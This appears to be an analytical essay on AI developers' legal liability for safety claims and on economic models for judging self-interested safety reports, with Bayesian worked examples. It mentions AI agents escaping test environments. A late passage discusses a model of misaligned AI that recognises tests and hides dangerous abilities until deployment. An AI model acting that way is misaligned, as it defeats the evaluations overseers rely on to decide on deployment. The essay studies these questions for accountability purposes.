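The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC was reportedly drafting orders for documents and testimony, but as of 7 October Brinsa had seen no report that the agency had sent them. The FTC had not said which products it was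 examining or whether it suspected deception.

The FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its agents run in an isolated environment but has never tested the isolation, the FTC can challenge the claim as unsupported without first proving that an agent has escaped or that the product is dangerous.

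Consumer law doesn't cover every false statement a developer makes. Anthropic falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, but did so in a test prompt, which is not an advertisement, though the same sentence in a sales presentation might be one. Brinsa also notes that the FTC plans to ask METR for information. This would give the agency evidence from outside the companies, but developers might become less willing to show evaluators records that a regulator could later obtain.

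### The European inquiries

The European Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, asking about the summer's break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

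The main legal question is whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. If the exemption applies, the Commission's strongest powers will not cover some of the activities where developers' assurances have most clearly failed.

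### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In the United States, a company doing this must give investors a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if, when the statement took effect, it was materially false or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

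Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them their own reason to question a safety claim before it appears in the filing.

If a company sold $10 billion of shares and they lost 10% of their value because a misstatement came to light, investors could claim up to $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

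The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was worded more confidently than the private one in saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. If such a sentence appeared in a registration statement, investors could argue that it was a half-truth, though they would also have to show that the difference mattered to the value of the shares. Statements elsewhere, such as in a system card, fall mainly under Rule 10b-5 instead, which requires investors to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless.

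Securities law protects investors, so it covers safety claims only where safety affects the value of the shares. A developer could mislead the public about a danger to other people without misleading investors about its profits. Companies also protect themselves by publishing long lists of possible risks, although American courts have held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

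### Whether liability makes developers say less

Companies can avoid liability for false statements by saying less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

Developers can also make their safety statements vaguer. For example, "Our filter blocked 99% of 5,000 attacks" can be checked against the test records, but "Our safeguards keep risk low" is hard to disprove unless the developer has defined "low". "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, and courts often dismiss claims over such phrases because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the last statement, even though it is the least useful to everyone else.

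The good-faith exception should reduce this effect, since a developer with reasonable evidence for a claim can make it safely. OpenAI and Anthropic have not gone silent either. Both published detailed accounts of their failures after SB 53 took effect, though victims already knew about some of the incidents. Nobody knows what the companies would have published without the law.

The Midas complaint shows why vagueness is the harder problem. Outsiders could identify the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised something specific. If OpenAI had written that it "may assign" tiers where appropriate, they would have had little to complain about. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see that a promise has been removed.

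California law requires large developers to include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so they cannot leave the assessments out entirely. But it does not specifically require the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards, such as how hard the developer tried to elicit dangerous abilities or what result would have changed its conclusion, so a short, uninformative summary might comply. Legislators could require those details, with a confidential version for regulators where publication would help attackers.

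Audits help most when they check something definite. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework will find nothing wrong if the framework is vague. If auditors also had to ask what evidence supported each public assurance, as the FTC does with advertising claims, they could report that "low risk" had no defined meaning, and developers would gain less from vague wording.

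Neither remedy fully avoids punishing candour. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, so other developers may admit less. SB 53 penalises failing to report an incident, not the incident itself, but reporting one does not protect a developer from a nuisance suit. Smaller penalties for companies that report promptly would preserve some reason to be open.

A law requiring more detail could also face a constitutional challenge. xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI believes the law compels speech and forces it to disclose trade secrets, and that others could use the same arguments against future transparency rules. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according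 to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer with specific evidence of harm might do better against a law that demanded full details of its safety tests.

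## Theory of how far a self-interested report should be believed

Legal penalties make lying riskier for a developer, but readers still have to decide how much to believe a report whose author benefits from a particular conclusion. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and company managers. Their models leave out a lot, but they show which features of a report should change a reader's mind, and roughly by how much.

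### Why bad results can come out anyway

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result. Economists call this argument unravelling, and *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) sets out the proof.

Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on the same safety test. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which. A developer can stay silent but cannot fake a score. If all five stay silent, readers will assume that each scored the average of 50, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing. The other four average 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and readers can work out that the remaining one scored 10. Readers therefore correctly treat silence as the worst possible result.

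The argument depends on the assumption that publishing has no downside. If publishing would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, some developers with decent scores will also stay silent, and outsiders won't be able to tell from silence alone which developers have bad scores.

Unravelling also requires readers to respond to small differences between scores. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that it can fail when readers can only accept or reject. Suppose a regulator allows any model it expects to score above 40. It would allow a silent developer's model, because the average is 50, so even the developer with a score of 90 has no reason to publish. The regulator can prevent this by assuming the worst about any developer that doesn't publish its score.

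### Why silence often works

For AI, the least realistic condition is that readers know what evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can keep quiet about facts that would affect their company's share price partly because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, give the example of a company developing a new product. The company speaks up if it learns that the product will sell but stays silent if it learns that it won't, and investors then treat it like a company that hasn't found out yet.

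The size of this effect depends on how likely the company is to have evidence. Suppose 75% of developers have run a test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the other 25% have not. Developers publish only if their score is higher than what readers assume about silent developers, and that assumption has to match the silent group's true average. Both conditions hold when the cutoff for publishing is 33. The silent group then consists of the untested quarter, which would average 50, and an equally large group with scores below 33, which averages about 17. Readers therefore treat a silent developer that scored 5 as if it had scored 33.

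If 99% of developers had run the test, silence would be worth only 9. Requiring developers to register which tests they run would therefore pressure them to publish bad results, even if the rule didn't require them to publish any results.

Hummel and colleagues also show that the kind of bad news a company discloses depends on its manager's motives. A manager who only wants a high share price discloses moderately bad news and hides the worst. If the manager's interests are close to the investors', the model predicts that the company discloses extremely bad news and withholds moderately bad news. They had not tested this prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer that admits a disaster also publishes its mediocre results.

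People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. This worked because many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right.

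People who read safety reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out. A partly complete report may not make them more careful either. Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, found that senders with two pieces of information disclosed more bad news than senders with one, because they expected that revealing only half would make receivers suspicious, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

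### Claims that nobody can verify

Unravelling also requires evidence that the sender cannot fake. A developer that writes "we judge the risk to be low" may give readers nothing to check. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a reader can learn from them. In the model, the sender can credibly convey only a range that contains the truth, and the reader benefits more when the two sides' interests are closer.

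For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants readers to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. Readers cannot trust an exact figure, because the developer would take 10 points off. But the developer can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. When the risk is exactly 70, it wants readers to believe 60. Saying "below" leads readers to estimate the risk at 35, and saying "above" leads them to estimate it at 85, both 25 points from 60. The developer therefore prefers to say "below" when the risk is under 70 and "above" when it is over 70, so it has no reason to lie.

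If the developer wanted readers to believe a figure 25 or more points too low, it would say "below" whatever the true figure was, and readers would learn nothing. A partly trustworthy developer may therefore be able to convey only vague categories through words alone. A developer that always wants to look as safe as possible cannot convey even those without evidence.

Most real claims fall between cheap talk and proof, because lying has some cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this cost, which may come from the chance of being audited and punished, the effort of faking the numbers or a dislike of lying. In the model, almost everyone exaggerates and receivers adjust for it, so a sender who tells the plain truth looks worse than they are. Higher costs reduce the exaggeration but do not remove it, and the senders with the most to boast about all make similar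 claims. When several developers claim excellent safety, a reader may therefore be unable to tell which claims are justified.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report should not change how likely a reader thinks the claim is.

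As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, so the odds that a given model has it are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A neutral tester mistakenly passes 20% of the dangerous models and correctly passes 95% of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers the odds to 0.053 and the chance of danger to 5%. The tester warns about the other 80% of dangerous models and the other 5% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a warning is therefore 16, which raises the chance of danger from 20% to 80%.

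Now suppose the developer tests the model itself and is reluctant to report danger. The developer passes 70% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones. After a pass, the chance of danger is 15%, three times as high as after a neutral tester's pass. After a warning, it is 88%. An interested party's reassurance is therefore weaker evidence than a neutral tester's, while its warning is stronger evidence.

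A reluctant developer's admissions of danger are stronger evidence than a neutral tester's, but that does not make up for its reassurances being weaker evidence. If 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the neutral tester passes 40 of the dangerous ones and the reluctant developer passes 140.

An admission also isn't more credible simply because it goes against the developer's interest. If the developer suppressed warnings at random, true and false ones would become rarer in the same proportion, and a warning would still mean an 80% chance of danger. The figure rises to 88% because the reluctant developer drops a larger share of the false warnings, which could happen if it carefully rechecks every bad result for mistakes. A developer that publishes bad results without checking them gives weaker warnings, however much it dislikes publishing them.

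People don't seem to make this adjustment well. In an experiment in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2023), participants could consult one of two biased sources. Each source told the truth if it knew the answer and otherwise gave its favourite one, so any statement against a source's bias had to be true. But participants were too sceptical of such statements and too trusting of those that matched the source's bias. Readers of AI safety reports who made the same mistake would believe reassurances too readily and give admissions too little weight.

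### When warnings pay

The example assumes that a developer would rather not report danger, but many critics think the opposite. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety concerns. Sharka says that AI progress has plateaued, that the companies train the alarming behaviour into their models, and that talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares. He also thinks the talk is meant to cause a delay, during which they could build systems that match their hype.

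OpenAI and Anthropic answer that their fears are real and come from private testing and models that Sharka has never seen. Outsiders cannot fully check that answer. But Sharka sells a competing product, and his claim of a plateau is hard to reconcile with the open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026. Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack on its own systems, so the attack was not invented for publicity.

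The more general complaint does not depend on Sharka. The columnist Olson thinks fear has worked brilliantly as a sales pitch (*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, 2026). Serazio similarly argues that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's power (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling".

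Others suspect a political motive. Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) cautions against letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it. Large companies can shape rules in ways that burden smaller rivals, who have fewer lawyers. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) quotes members of Congress from both parties who responded to warnings about AI by calling for regulation or guardrails. But the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, so that law mostly burdens the companies giving the warnings.

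There is also evidence that many of the people giving the warnings believe them. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and later resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt", according to a broadcast by TPT. He added that executives tone down their fears for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff earnestly believe this and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade, The Rundown AI reports. Hubinger also said today's models are low risk. Coxon gave up a job to say this, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, but sincere people can be wrong, and a company can profit from its employees' fears even when they are real.

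Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. The investor Gavin Baker argued that Anthropic's warnings feed a public backlash against AI, according to the business blog Enterprise DNA. Fortune (2026) compares the company with airlines, which learned long ago not to use the word "safety" in advertising because it reminds people of danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that upbeat marketing would win back trust. He said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

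Nobody has measured whether warnings help or hurt developers overall. If they do pay, the example changes considerably. Suppose an eager developer gives a warning for 90% of dangerous models and also for 40% of safe ones:

| Who reports | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 20% | 95% | 5% | 80% |
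| Reluctant developer | 70% | 99% | 15% | 88% |
| Eager developer | 10% | 60% | 4% | 36% |

A warning from the eager developer still raises the chance of danger from 20% to 36%, but a warning from the other kind raises it to 88%. Readers who think each kind equally likely should put the chance at 42% after a warning, rather than midway between 36% and 88%, because the eager developer gives far more warnings and so probably gave this one.

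The same company can be eager to share one kind of bad news and reluctant to share another. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it disclosed a danger and also told customers that the model was extremely good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors did not promote its products. It makes sense to read the first kind of statement as coming from an eager developer and the second as coming from a reluctant one. Vague warnings about future AI are the easiest to exaggerate, because companies risk little by making them and nobody can check them yet.

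### Questions that change the likelihood ratio

Readers rarely know any of these percentages, but they can ask what would raise or lower them. The most important one for judging a reassurance is how often a dangerous model would have received the same report.

How far to believe a developer's safety report depends first on who chose the test. A test that every model passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, however carefully the developer runs it, so passing it is no evidence of safety. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) models a researcher who can tilt a trial by choosing who takes part, who gets the treatment, or which results to report. The first and last of these have counterparts in AI, where a developer can choose which prompts go into a test and which scores go into the system card. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) finds that the sender, meaning the party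 that reports the result, will choose a pass/fail test when the test often produces no evidence and the sender can pretend that it produced none. A bare "pass" from a developer that chose both the test and the pass mark is therefore weaker evidence than a full set of scores.

The freedom to hide failures can also make risky choices attractive. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The certain project is worth more on average. But if investors expect the manager to choose it, they value the company at 4 even when it announces no result, so the manager can gain by taking the gamble, announcing the result if it is 6 and hiding it if it is 0. By the same reasoning, a developer that can hide bad scores has a reason to prefer erratic tests, since they sometimes produce a very good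 score.

Readers also need to know how many tests the developer ran. It might run the neutral tester's test five times and publish only the best result. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model passes at least once 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe model almost always does. The chance that a model with a published pass is dangerous is then 14%, nearly the same as with the reluctant developer, even though each run was fair.

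This kind of selection may matter more than outright concealment. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment in which senders chose genuine evidence from a larger pool. They found that selecting evidence often distorted communication more than withholding it did. They also found that some receivers partly ignored the selection, and that a minority of senders disclosed more than the theory predicted.

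A pass is more informative if the developer fixed the criterion beforehand. If the developer can find a reason to relax the pass mark after half of all failures, it will pass 60% of dangerous models instead of 20%, and a model that passes will have a 13% chance of being dangerous. If it can always find a reason, every model will pass and the chance of being dangerous will stay at 20%. This is why it mattered that OpenAI had not said what result would have led it to rate o3 as "High" for biology.

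Open data help too, provided they include the tests the developer didn't like. However, Herresthal (2022) shows in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that hidden safety testing, where the tester can choose what to disclose, sometimes leaves both the tester and the person deciding about the product better off than observable testing does. Nobody has shown that AI testing meets the conditions for this, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that full publication is always best.

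A self-interested claim is also more credible if someone else had the means and a reason to contradict it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a dispute over damages in which one lawyer wants a high award and the other wants a low one. The first lawyer names a figure. The second can prove any false figure wrong, but can't prove which figure is right. If the judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second refutes it, the first lawyer has to tell the truth, because the second would expose any exaggeration.

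An AI developer's competitors would gladly dispute its claims, but they usually can't test an unreleased model or see the private records. An evaluator with inside access can refute more claims, as METR did with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had accelerated its research. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when a second team might repeat their readings. When a claim comes with a machine-checked proof, anyone with enough computing power can expose it if it's false, so it hardly matters who made the claim.

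Finally, a developer must stand to lose something by making a false claim. The expected loss is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 10%, a $1 million penalty costs a developer only $100,000 on average. Raising the chance of detection, through better records and outside access, can therefore deter false claims as much as raising the penalty. Losing customers or staff may hurt a developer more than a fine, but only if those people find out that the claim was false.

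One bad answer can outweigh several good ones. For example, if a developer ran 50 tests and published only one, the published result is weak evidence even if its data are open and its criterion was fixed.

### Whether physics claims and safety tests are comparable

A sceptic could object that a disputed quantum wire is a poor guide to whether an AI model is dangerous. The Delft physicists claimed that something existed, while AI developers often claim that a danger is absent, which no number of failed attempts to find it can fully prove.

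An AI model may recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned. If the evaluator rejects the AI, both score 0. If the evaluator deploys it, the AI scores 1 for taking its preferred action, and the evaluator scores 1 or −1 depending on what that action is. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A well-designed test prevents this by making it impossible for the AI to tell testing from deployment.

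Suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the neutral tester's test and always hide their ability. The tester then passes 60% of dangerous models. The chance that a model is dangerous if it passes rises from 5% to 14%, and the chance that it is dangerous if the tester issues a warning falls from 80% to 67%. A developer's reluctance to warn made its warnings more convincing, but a model that hides its ability makes both passes and warnings less informative, which the tester's honesty alone cannot fix.

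These differences are good reasons not to transfer numbers from physics to AI. Even if we knew what share of Majorana papers failed, we could not assume that the same share of safety assurances will fail. But the differences don't change the calculation, which works for any claim once someone has estimated how often each report would appear if the claim were true and if it were false. The Delft team searched for plateaus at 2e²/h, which made a positive result likely whether or not there was a Majorana state. A developer that looks only for reassuring scores similarly makes a pass likely whether or not its model is safe.

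AI claims are easier to check than the Delft result in one respect, because a developer can give an evaluator an exact copy of the model it tested. The Delft wires were delicate and no two were quite alike, so another laboratory that failed to replicate the result could always blame its own devices.
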